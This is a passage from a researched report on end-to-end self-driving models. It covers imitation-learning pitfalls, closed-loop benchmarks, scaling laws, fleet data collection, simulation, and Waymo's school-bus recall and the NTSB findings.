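Real driving lies between these extremes, because a car can usually steer back to its lane. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) used this to propose a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The current model drives, an expert gives the correct action for each situation the model reaches, and engineers add these answers to the training data and retrain the model. After enough rounds, the data cover the model's own mistakes. If the expert could recover from those mistakes within a few steps, the extra error grows in proportion to T.

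This worked in a racing game, but on a public road it would mean letting a half-trained model make mistakes in traffic. Its theoretical advantage over plain imitation is also limited. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, methods that can question an expert do no better than plain imitation. The guarantee by Ross and colleagues also loses its advantage when one mistake can make the rest of the drive go badly, as a collision would.

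### Teaching recovery with disturbed trajectories

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving model at Waymo and Google without putting it in danger. The model takes in a top-down drawing of the scene, which shows the road, the route, the traffic lights and the objects detected by a separate perception system, and returns a trajectory. Because it relies on that separate system, it is not fully end-to-end.

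The training data contained 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving, but imitation alone was not enough. For example, the model got stuck behind or hit a vehicle parked on a narrow street when it could have edged past.

The researchers therefore altered some recorded trajectories. They kept the start and end of each one but moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the new point and discarded paths that curved too sharply to be practical. The second half of each altered example shows the car returning to its original course. The researchers gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones in training so that the model wouldn't learn to swerve.

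Some altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. Imitating these would be harmful, so Bansal and colleagues added losses to the training, including one that penalises overlap between the car's predicted position and any other object. This gave the model examples of collisions to avoid, which the recordings of careful drivers lacked.

The finished model drove a real car through turns and past stop signs and traffic lights. The researchers thought that merging and other highly interactive situations might also require reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, usually in simulation.

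ChauffeurNet's remedy is easier to use with a separate perception stage, because moving a car half a metre in a drawing takes only a simple calculation. With raw camera input, engineers would also need to generate the images the cameras would have recorded from the new position.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Bansal and colleagues also found that a model that receives the car's own past motion can learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down. This works on recordings, where a human has begun to brake, but a car driven by the model would never begin to brake. The researchers therefore hid the past motion in half the training examples, so that the model had to rely on other cues to stop.

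de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give a similar example. Two models learn to drive from images taken inside a car. One sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other has the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the second brakes for pedestrians, but the first waits for the light, which is an effect of braking.

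The error can go unnoticed because it barely lowers accuracy on recorded driving. Suppose a driver brakes for five seconds in every 250, and a model makes ten predictions a second. A rule that repeats whatever the car did a tenth of a second ago is wrong only when braking starts and when it ends, or twice in 2,500 predictions. The rule is 99.92 percent accurate on the recording, but a car that followed it from a steady speed would never brake.

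The paper reprints results from an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that show the same pattern. The experiment compared two versions of a driving model that differed only in whether they received the car's past positions. It measured each version's perplexity, which is lower when the model better matches recorded driving it had not trained on.

| Input | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
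|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The results varied widely, especially for collisions, but the version that looked better on recordings did worse on every measure of driving. Removing information about the past is a crude solution because some of it is useful, such as whether a pedestrian who is now hidden was visible a second ago.

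As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs cause the expert's actions. They train one network to drive with any combination of inputs hidden, then try different combinations in the environment or ask an expert about the cases where the network's actions differ most between combinations. Twenty inputs give more than a million combinations, so the method has to search them efficiently. The method is easiest to apply when the inputs are separate facts, such as "brake light on", which a raw camera image does not provide.

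### Good scores without looking at the road

The same shortcut affected a common test of end-to-end models, which measures how far the model's planned path is from the human driver's. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) showed that a model given little more than the car's own speed and motion could achieve errors similar to those of complex models that processed camera images.

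A model that ignores the road ahead can score better than one that responds to it, because cars usually continue what they are doing. Suppose that in 95 of 100 recordings the car keeps its course, and a model that simply extends the car's current motion is off by 0.3 metres. In the other five, the car brakes or swerves for an obstacle, and the model is off by 4 metres. Its average error is 0.49 metres. A second model that responds to the road ahead and is off by 0.5 metres every time scores slightly worse, although only the first would hit the obstacles.

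A low error on an open-loop test is poor evidence that an end-to-end model has learned to perceive anything. Closed-loop tests are harder to pass without perception, because the car must begin each manoeuvre itself.

### Changing one thing at a time

Even in a closed-loop test, a model can score well by memorising if the test repeats its training scenarios, as common benchmarks in the driving simulator CARLA do. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of routes to measure how models handle unfamiliar situations. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic. One is familiar from standard CARLA, and the other makes a single change from one of 17 scenario classes, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or removing the warning sign from a construction site.

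The researchers tested seven learned models, running each with three random seeds. The table shows the percentage of routes they drove successfully.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
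| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | True simulator data | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8% |

The learned models' success rate fell by an average of 15 percentage points, a relative drop of 22.8 percent. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop even though it is only a planner and receives exact object positions from the simulator, so perfect perception would not be enough to prevent these failures.

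The rule-based driver's high score shows that the routes could be completed. It is not fair evidence for handwritten rules, because the researchers had extended this driver to handle the new scenarios.

Gerstenecker and colleagues also compared how different kinds of change affected the four learned models that did well on familiar routes. The next table shows the percentage rise or fall in a score that combines the success rate with a driving score.

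| What the change requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road | −46.6 | −64.2 | −43.9 | −59.7 |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle or layout | −27.1 | −32.2 | −30.6 | −44.4 |
| Slowing or stopping for an unfamiliar cause | −5.6 | −9.0 | −7.8 | −6.2 |
| Ignoring something harmless | +4.1 | −5.9 | −2.2 | −13.7 |

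The models often slowed for an unfamiliar animal, especially one with long legs, such as a deer or zebra. They did worse with pigs and crocodiles. Three of the four models stopped at partly covered stop signs as reliably as at uncovered ones. SimLingo's stop infractions rose from 6 to 33 percent, but mainly because it stopped too far from the line.

The models relied heavily on familiar cues to respond to obstacles in the lane. When a construction site had no cones, only the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, even though it still had the sign's position. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when the main warning sign was missing. It also drove into large objects that were plainly visible in its lidar data but for which it predicted no box. An end-to-end model can therefore fail to react to an unknown object, much as a detector with a fixed list of classes can.

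In the most extreme test, a wall blocked the whole road. All four models scored close to 100 on the same route without the wall and 0 with it. Most of the walls carried a full-size picture of a road. SimLingo treated the picture as real and used it to identify a vehicle. Such a picture is very unlikely on a real street, but the models also failed to stop reliably for ordinary trucks and hay bales across the road.

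Some pairs isolate the effect of unfamiliarity better than others. Routes with an animal are paired with routes with a pedestrian, and the car must yield in both. Routes with a blocked road are paired with empty roads, which are easier to drive even for a model that has seen blocked roads before. The large drops for new behaviour therefore reflect added difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. CARLA's training scenarios also included no obstacles that a car had to wait behind, while a commercial fleet will have recorded many.

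Later models do better overall but still lose a similar share of their performance. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for five more models.

| Model | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | 21.1% |
| TFv6 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 24.3% |
| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 | 17.6% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7 | 62.7 | 17.2% |
| BLUE | 84.0 | 59.0 | 29.8% |

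BridgeDrive raised the best success rate on changed routes from 61 to 75 percent, but it still failed five times as often on those routes as on familiar ones. The average relative drop for these five models was 22 percent, almost the same as for the original seven.

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads, because CARLA is only partly realistic. The benchmark also includes no modular system with learned perception and handwritten planning rules, so it does not show which design is safer. It is still good evidence that end-to-end training alone does not produce a general idea of free and blocked space.

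### What language pretraining is meant to add

Some recent driving models start from a vision-language model already trained on huge numbers of images and texts, most of them unrelated to driving. The driving data may not include a horse on a road, but the earlier training probably included pictures of horses and text about how they can bolt. Developers hope the model can apply this knowledge to rare events. Many of these models also generate a short description or explanation of the scene before choosing a path.

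Fail2Drive offers little support for this hope so far. SimLingo, which uses a vision-language model, had the largest drop of the six models that drove from sensor data. Orion, which also includes a language model, had the smallest, but it succeeded on only 52 percent of the familiar routes. When pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo collided in 87 percent of cases. Its written output often described a car or cyclist that was not there, probably because its training texts usually gave one of these as the reason for following slowly.

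Ling and colleagues tested more directly whether writing text helps the model drive. They ran SimLingo repeatedly on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, with and without the text. The text improved driving on 14.5 percent of routes, made it worse on 23.6 percent and had no clear effect on the rest. The success rate was about 67 percent with text at every step and about 70 percent without any.

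Their own system, BLUE, adds a small network that reads SimLingo's internal values and decides when to generate text. This raised the success rate to 76 percent and cut the average computing time per step from 1.4 to 0.55 seconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 19 metres in 1.4 seconds, so the longer delay alone would be a serious problem on that hardware. On Fail2Drive's changed routes, BLUE raised SimLingo's success rate only from 55 to 59 percent.

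These experiments measure the value of having a model write text while it drives, not the value of pretraining. A fair test of pretraining would compare two driving models that differ only in whether they started from a vision-language model. The earlier results on real recordings, from Alpamayo 1.5 and Waymo's rare-event set WOD-E2E, also give reason for caution.

### Failing to see or failing to reason

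When a vision-language model makes a mistake, the visual information it needed may not have reached its final layers, or the model may have failed to use it. The first problem might require a better image encoder, and the second might require different training in how to connect that information with words and actions.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) distinguished between models lacking visual information and failing to use it. They made sets of simulated street images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way an object faced. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to tell the images apart. When a model answers a question wrongly, the researchers call it a cognitive failure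 if the probe succeeds, since the information was there but the model did not use it, and a perceptual failure if the probe finds no such information.

They tested six versions of small models, with fewer than 4 billion parameters, because larger ones do not run on typical car computers. All six clearly encoded whether an object was present, but none explicitly encoded its orientation. The signal weakened quickly as objects moved further away. Both weaknesses matter because a car at speed has to respond to distant objects, and a vehicle's orientation is a clue to where it will go next.

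In some cases the probe found the information but the model still answered wrongly, so both kinds of failure occurred. The two can't always be told apart, because the network may store information in a more complex form that a linear probe misses. The models answered questions in words, so the results may not fully apply to models trained to output a path.

Larger models also have trouble connecting perception with decisions. Tang and colleagues tested models on 6,650 multiple-choice questions about real street images. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, scored highest overall. It picked the object that mattered most for the driving decision 67 percent of the time, but the best action only 57 percent of the time. Its lowest score was 46 percent, for identifying special circumstances such as roadworks or accidents. Newer models may do better.

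For two sizes of the Qwen model, the correlations between perception and decision scores were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. Recognising the important object is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will choose the right action.

Tang and colleagues also tested models on 60 pairs of very similar images. If a model's answers to the two images were independent, a model with 60 percent accuracy would get both right in 36 percent of pairs. Almost all the models got both right less often than this calculation would predict from their accuracy, though the difference was statistically significant for only a few. This may be because models give similar images the same answer even when a small detail calls for a different action.

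The driving tests also show both kinds of failure. On one blocked road in Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed. It predicted no bounding box for the unfamiliar obstacles.

### What makers claim and what crash records can show

Tesla describes recent versions of FSD as a single end-to-end neural network, and Waymo also trains its hybrid design end to end. Outsiders cannot verify how much of either system is learned and how much is handwritten rules.

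A crash record can show the car's speed, when it braked and what its cameras recorded. In the Tempe case, investigators could also trace how the software's classification of the pedestrian and prediction of her path changed, because Uber's modular system had stored both. A network that outputs only a path does not provide this information. If it drives into a visible obstacle, the record does not show whether it failed to detect the obstacle, misinterpreted it or chose the wrong path.

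Objects explicitly recorded in the log help narrow down the cause of a failure, but they do not prove that the network used them to choose its path. The maker could test this by replaying the sensor data with the obstacle removed or replaced, much as Fail2Drive changes one element of a route. If the planned path stays the same, the obstacle had no influence on it. The test requires the exact software version that was driving, which outsiders normally do not have.

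Comparing the crash rates of Tesla's and Waymo's cars cannot isolate the effect of end-to-end training, because the cars also differ in their sensors, whether a human supervises them and where they drive.

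## How much do more data, simulation and retraining help?

Modular and end-to-end systems both learn from recordings, so developers of both try to fix failures by collecting more recordings, generating artificial ones and retraining. The first hours of data from an unfamiliar place can help a great deal, but the gains shrink quickly once the data cover a situation well.

### How a fleet collects its own training data

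A large fleet records far more than it can upload or label. Tesla's cars drive about 206 million miles a day, according to the company. If they sent one clip per 1,000 miles, Tesla would receive 206,000 clips a day. If each clip took ten minutes to label by hand, a day's clips would take more than 34,000 hours. Software on the car therefore has to choose which moments to save, and other software has to do most of the labelling.

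Cars commonly save a clip when a driver takes over, which often means the software was about to make a mistake. They also commonly save one when two models produce different outputs, or when a model's decision differs from the driver's. Tesla uses "shadow mode" for this, in which software processes live sensor data and makes decisions but does not control the car. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing software this way in 2017.

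Engineers can also have the fleet search for a particular object. Arrow's *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained*, an account by an electronics distributor, describes the case of a bicycle on a car rack. If the detector reports a separate bicycle there, the forecaster could predict a cyclist riding just behind a car at motorway speed. Tesla had its fleet search for other bicycles on or near cars. Staff sorted the results into real bicycles, bicycles mounted behind a car, bicycles on a roof and none of these. Tesla then retrained the network and ran it in shadow mode.

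Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* is more general. It describes clips of several megabytes that cars collect for fleet learning "only in limited scenarios", and data that cars generate after events such as a collision or a software failure.

Labelling software can use later images to label earlier ones. For example, a cyclist who is 10 pixels tall in the image at 100 metres will be 50 pixels tall at 20 metres, so the software can identify the cyclist in the later image and follow the track backwards to label the earlier ones. The software can also use a network too large and slow to run in a car. According to CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021), Tesla built an automatic labelling system because it had more data than its human labellers could handle.

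Waymo's driverless cars have no driver to take over, so a model called the Critic searches their logs for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the Critic, the driving model and the simulator from the same base model, so all three may share the same weaknesses.

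Every trigger for saving a clip requires a person or a model to react. If both models miss a ladder at the edge of the lane and the driver keeps going, the car doesn't save the clip.

Retraining can also make a model worse at something it used to do well. Engineers check for this with regression tests, which run each new version on a stored set of earlier situations. Even if a model passes 300 out of 300 independent tests of one kind of situation, its true failure rate there could be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

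Outsiders cannot verify how well these loops work, because the clips, labels and test results are private. Waymo's accounts do not include figures for how often retraining fixes the failure that prompted it, or how often it causes a new one.

### How much more data halves the error?

Researchers describe the benefit of more data with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the errors of models trained on different amounts. A common form is

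error = a × D^(−b) + c

where D is the amount of data, b determines how fast the error falls, and c is the error that remains however much data there is. If c is zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from Waymo, is the largest such study of forecasting. It used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human test drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The researchers trained 84 models to forecast how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds, based on the previous five seconds. The largest model had 118 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

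Training loss fell with training compute C, following a power law plus a constant. To make the best use of compute, the number of parameters should grow as C^0.63 and the number of training examples as C^0.44. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), presents these as newly established laws, but the paper's claims are more cautious. The largest computing budget it tested was only a few hundred times the smallest, and a parabola fitted the displacement errors better than a power law. The constant could reflect how unpredictable people are, but Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely comes from the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the few details the model receives from perception.

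Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured an exponent b of 0.188 for an end-to-end model. Their study with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto used up to 4 million driving examples, about 30,000 hours. Halving the average displacement error would take 2^(1/0.188), or about 40, times as much data. If computing power grew with data as in Waymo's study, it would have to increase about 4,400-fold. The 4,400 figure is only a rough illustration, because the two studies trained different kinds of model.

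Sometimes more data alone cannot halve the error at all. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera-based model at the chipmaker NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. Their fitted formula for the final displacement error, scaled so that the largest error is 1, is

error = 1.358 × h^(−0.396) + 0.543

where h is the number of hours. At 8,192 hours the error is about 0.58, so even unlimited data would reduce it by only about 7 percent. The researchers estimate that a 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5 percent improvement 273,000.

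The limit came partly from the model. A version with a larger image network needed about 3,000 hours of data to reach the error that the smaller one reached with 8,192. A company that only adds data may therefore conclude too early that performance has reached its limit.

### Does the driving improve too?

The three studies disagree about closed-loop results. Baniodeh and colleagues adapted their models to drive through 30-second simulated scenarios. They counted a run as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. As computing power increased, failures fell along a curve similar to that of the training loss. But this count combines collisions with excessive caution, so it does not show how fast collisions fell.

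In the study by Zheng and colleagues, closed-loop scores did not follow a power law. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. The NVIDIA model was tested on two simulated motorway routes with little traffic. The distance it drove before leaving the road stopped growing at about 1 kilometre, after 256 hours of training data.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that Waymo's model received a map and a list of objects, so its simulator did not have to produce realistic images. The other two models drove from simulated camera images, and flaws in those images may have worsened their results. Naumann and colleagues altered their training images to reduce this problem, but the plateau remained. They suspect that the build-up of small steering errors described earlier is part of the cause. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous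 Driving*, a 2026 paper on the same question, also singles out Waymo's study because its open-loop and closed-loop results matched more closely.

Rare failures can persist even where both kinds of score improve. Suppose 999 of 1,000 scenes are ordinary, with an average error of 1 metre, and one is rare, with an error of 10 metres. If more data halves the error in the ordinary scenes and leaves the rare one unchanged, the overall average falls from 1.009 metres to 0.51 metres. The car is still no safer in the rare scene, where it is most likely to crash.

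Collecting more examples of a specific rare situation can be much more efficient than collecting more data in general. Zheng and colleagues chose two types of scenario that their model handled badly and doubled the number of examples of each, keeping the total at 2 million. Errors in those scenarios fell by 9.7 to 16.9 percent, and quadrupling the examples cut them by 22.8 to 32.9 percent.

These increases took only hundreds or thousands of examples, whereas doubling the whole dataset would take 2 million more and, according to the study's power law, reduce the average error by about 12 percent. But targeted collection works only for situations engineers have already identified, and the rare-event arithmetic given earlier shows that many others may remain unseen.

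### Learning a new place without new labels

In self-training, a detector produces its own labels for a new place. Engineers first train it on labelled recordings from the original place, then run it on unlabelled recordings from the new one. They keep the boxes it predicts with high confidence, retrain it on these pseudo-labels and repeat the process.

In *ST3D*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) developed an early self-training method for lidar. They first trained the detector on the old data, randomly enlarging and shrinking objects so that it would depend less on the car sizes in one place. They then alternated between updating the pseudo-labels, using stored earlier ones, and retraining the detector on them.

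*Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhao, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes a newer method, MMAssist, which uses two copies of the detector: a "teacher" that produces labels and a "student" that learns from them. Each update moves the teacher's parameters only 0.1 percent of the way towards the student's, so a few bad examples hardly affect the labels. A separate image detector adds labels for objects more than 30 metres away, which the lidar detector often misses. Once trained, the student needs only lidar.

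The table gives average precision for cars in three dimensions, using the same detector design throughout.

| Move | No adaptation | ST3D | MMAssist | Trained with local labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to KITTI | 37.2 | 70.9 | 78.1 | 82.5 |
| Waymo to KITTI | 22.0 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 21.5 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 38.6 |

MMAssist closed 90 percent of the gap to a locally trained detector in the first move and 84 percent in the second, but only 32 percent in the third, where the detector also had to work with the much sparser lidar points in nuScenes.

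The simpler method described earlier, which corrects for average car size, scored 63.6 in the move from Waymo to KITTI, almost as high as ST3D. Much of ST3D's gain there may therefore come from better box sizes. Neither method helped much in the move to nuScenes.

Self-training can also reinforce the detector's mistakes. Suppose engineers keep every predicted box with a confidence above 0.6 as a training label. If the detector classifies an advertising pillar as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.7, the pillar becomes a training example of a pedestrian, and that confidence may rise to 0.9 in the next round. If the detector classifies a cargo tricycle as a cyclist with a confidence of only 0.5, the tricycle gets no label, so training treats it as background and the confidence may fall to 0.3.

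One remedy is to compare labels over time. According to Zhao and colleagues, ST3D's successor, *ST3D++* (2021), uses earlier pseudo-labels to vote on new ones. Another remedy is to have several networks vote, as in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which adapts a model from German to Chinese streets. The paper reports that final accuracy depended directly on the quality of the pseudo-labels.

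If three networks each mislabel 10 percent of points and their errors are independent, a majority vote mislabels only 2.8 percent. But networks trained on the same German recordings are likely to make many of the same mistakes in China, so the real benefit will be smaller.

*SimFuse3D* (2026) lists further remedies, such as replacing doubtful objects with ones the detector is confident about, or balancing the labels between classes. These methods improve labels for classes the detector already has, so an autorickshaw would still get a wrong label, or none, if no class fits it.

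### From replayed logs to generated worlds

Simulation lets developers test and train a model on situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage on a road. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive, so the other road users cannot react to what the model does. If the model brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may drive straight through the simulated car. Developers can replace some of these road users with learned models that react, as Baniodeh and colleagues did.

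A model that drives from camera images also needs new images whenever it leaves the recorded path. Developers can reconstruct the scene in 3D from the recorded images, often as a cloud of small coloured blobs called Gaussian splats, and render new images from other positions. Zheng and colleagues tested their model this way. The rendered images get worse further from the recorded path, because the recording may not show things like the far side of a parked van.

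A generative world model can fill in such missing views or create a whole scene, because it has learned from video how scenes look and change. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo's version produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control the car's actions, rearrange the road layout and other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded street with floating furniture.

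A common objection to generated scenes is that a generator trained on a fleet's recordings may have the same gaps as the recordings. It may omit or misrepresent situations the fleet has never met, and tests in simulation would then miss the same failures as tests on recordings. A Waymo spokeswoman acknowledged to TTNews that traditional simulators "are constrained by the on-road data they collect". Waymo replies that its new model can show events its fleet never recorded, because Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos.

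This reply is convincing for how things look, but less so for lidar. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so the model had to learn to convert video to lidar from Waymo's own recordings, which presumably include few elephants. The same problem arises when the model converts ordinary dashcam footage into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers this its most realistic option because the scene is real, but the lidar data are still generated.

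Engineers also have to think of a scene before they can request it. Testing a car with a simulated elephant does not reveal odd combinations of ordinary things, such as the four harmless conditions behind Waymo's collision with a utility pole.

Waymo also uses its simulator to train the driving model by reinforcement learning, so unrealistic simulation can lead to bad driving habits. If simulated drivers always make room, for example, the model may learn to push into gaps.

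Waymo reported no measured gain on real roads when it announced its World Model. A fair test would be to train two copies of a driving model, only one of them with generated scenes, and compare them on real rare events that neither had seen. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace experience of driverless operation.

### Entering a new city or country

A company that relies on detailed maps first maps the new area. Test drivers then supervise the cars, and each time they step in, engineers learn about a local difference that the software handles badly. The engineers retrain the models where necessary and repeat the tests before removing the driver. Waymo says its maps give this process a head start and help the car in poor visibility or on complicated roads.

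A map shows lanes and crossings, but not whether local drivers usually yield at them. The models have to learn such habits from local traffic, and Waymo's scaling study suggests that they can learn them partly from recordings of other drivers. When Baniodeh and colleagues left the recording car's own path out of the training data, ten miles of recordings were about as useful for training as two or three miles that included it. All the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so the result may not apply to footage from other vehicles.

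The most detailed public figures on how much a driving model must relearn in a new country come from Wayve, a British company whose end-to-end model drives without detailed maps. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* describes the model's move from Britain to the US, where people drive on the other side of the road. The model did worse at first, but training on 100 hours of US driving improved its performance fivefold, and a further 400 hours led to a 40-fold improvement. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, it then came close to its British level.

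If both improvements are relative to the first US tests, five times as much local data made performance eight times better. That is a far larger gain than in the scaling studies, where the extra recordings mostly repeated what the model had already learned. Wayve's figures fit the idea that a little data helps most in conditions the training data barely covers, but these reports do not define "performance", so the figures are not directly comparable with displacement errors.

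Wayve reports a similar pattern in Japan. EVMagz writes that performance there doubled within a month, with only 1 percent of the data collected locally. Japanese data made up 2 percent of the training data for the later model for all countries, which also improved in Britain, Germany and the US. The company made other improvements too, so it is unclear how much the Japanese data contributed to the gains.

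Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a broader trial, in which one model drove in 90 cities without retraining for any of them. Wayve already had data from all but about 13 of the cities (14 percent), though its data from another 47 percent was sparse. By 2026 the total had passed 500 cities, according to a statement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve.

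Human drivers supervised the 90-city trial, and Wayve does not report how often they had to step in. The cars drove for just over 10,000 hours, an average of about 111 hours per city, or about 2,200 miles at 20 miles an hour. Even if a car had driven that distance without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as one per 740 miles, at 95 percent confidence. The trial is good evidence that much of what a model learns carries over to new cities, but it cannot show that the model is ready to drive there without supervision.

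## Do software fixes stop the failures they were made for?

A driverless-car company corrects most faults by updating its whole fleet's software, which can take only days. If the fault is a safety defect, the company must also file a recall with NHTSA, even when every car already has the new software. Waymo's recall over school buses is a good test of such fixes because a school district kept reporting violations after the update.

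### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers must wait until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. Atlanta's school district reported six cases between May and 11 November 2025 in which a Waymo car drove past such a bus, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's district counted 19 from the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of the Austin cases, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Nobody was hurt. After a media report, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

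NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, in broad use from mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The updated software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

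The fault therefore began in behaviour prediction and led to a violation because the planner ranked clearing the way above waiting for the bus. Waymo changed that ranking, which is a sensible fix because it works even when the prediction is wrong. However, it does not address other causes of the same violation, such as a failure to recognise the bus's signals.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company installed the update between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November.

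The August release cannot explain every case, because Atlanta's count starts in May. Waymo dates the first known event from this fault to 22 September and describes an increase in how often its cars passed buses, which implies that they had sometimes done so before, for other reasons.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after a software update meant to prevent it, though Waymo said the update made them better than human drivers in this situation. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it of software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have had the old software, but Wilkins' *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* cites at least one violation after 17 November, when the installation was complete.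 More followed on 12 and 14 January 2026, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The query was still open on 20 November.

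NHTSA's reason and Waymo's reply can both be correct. Suppose a fleet passed 20 buses illegally in the two months before an update and 30 in the twelve months after it. Most of the violations came after the update, but the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5.

Waymo went about seven months without a citation, including the summer holidays and four school months. At the earlier rate of 12 citations in 51 days, or about seven a month, those four months would have brought nearly 30. Zero citations is good evidence of improvement, unless enforcement also became laxer. It does not show that violations stopped, because a citation requires someone to record the event and act on it, and the first event in Waymo's own chronology did not lead to one.

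### The car that stopped, asked and drove on

The 12 January violation happened differently. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus had stopped on an undivided Austin street at about 7:55 am, in daylight and clear weather. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

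The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

The car's first action was correct. Its request for help suggests that the software was too uncertain about the signals to decide alone, although NTSB has not published the software's own estimate. The uncertainty did no harm while the car stood still.

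The human worker gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not reported what the worker could see, how long they had to answer, or whether the video was clear. If the worker saw a few seconds of video between two flashes, the remedy would be different than if they misread the question.

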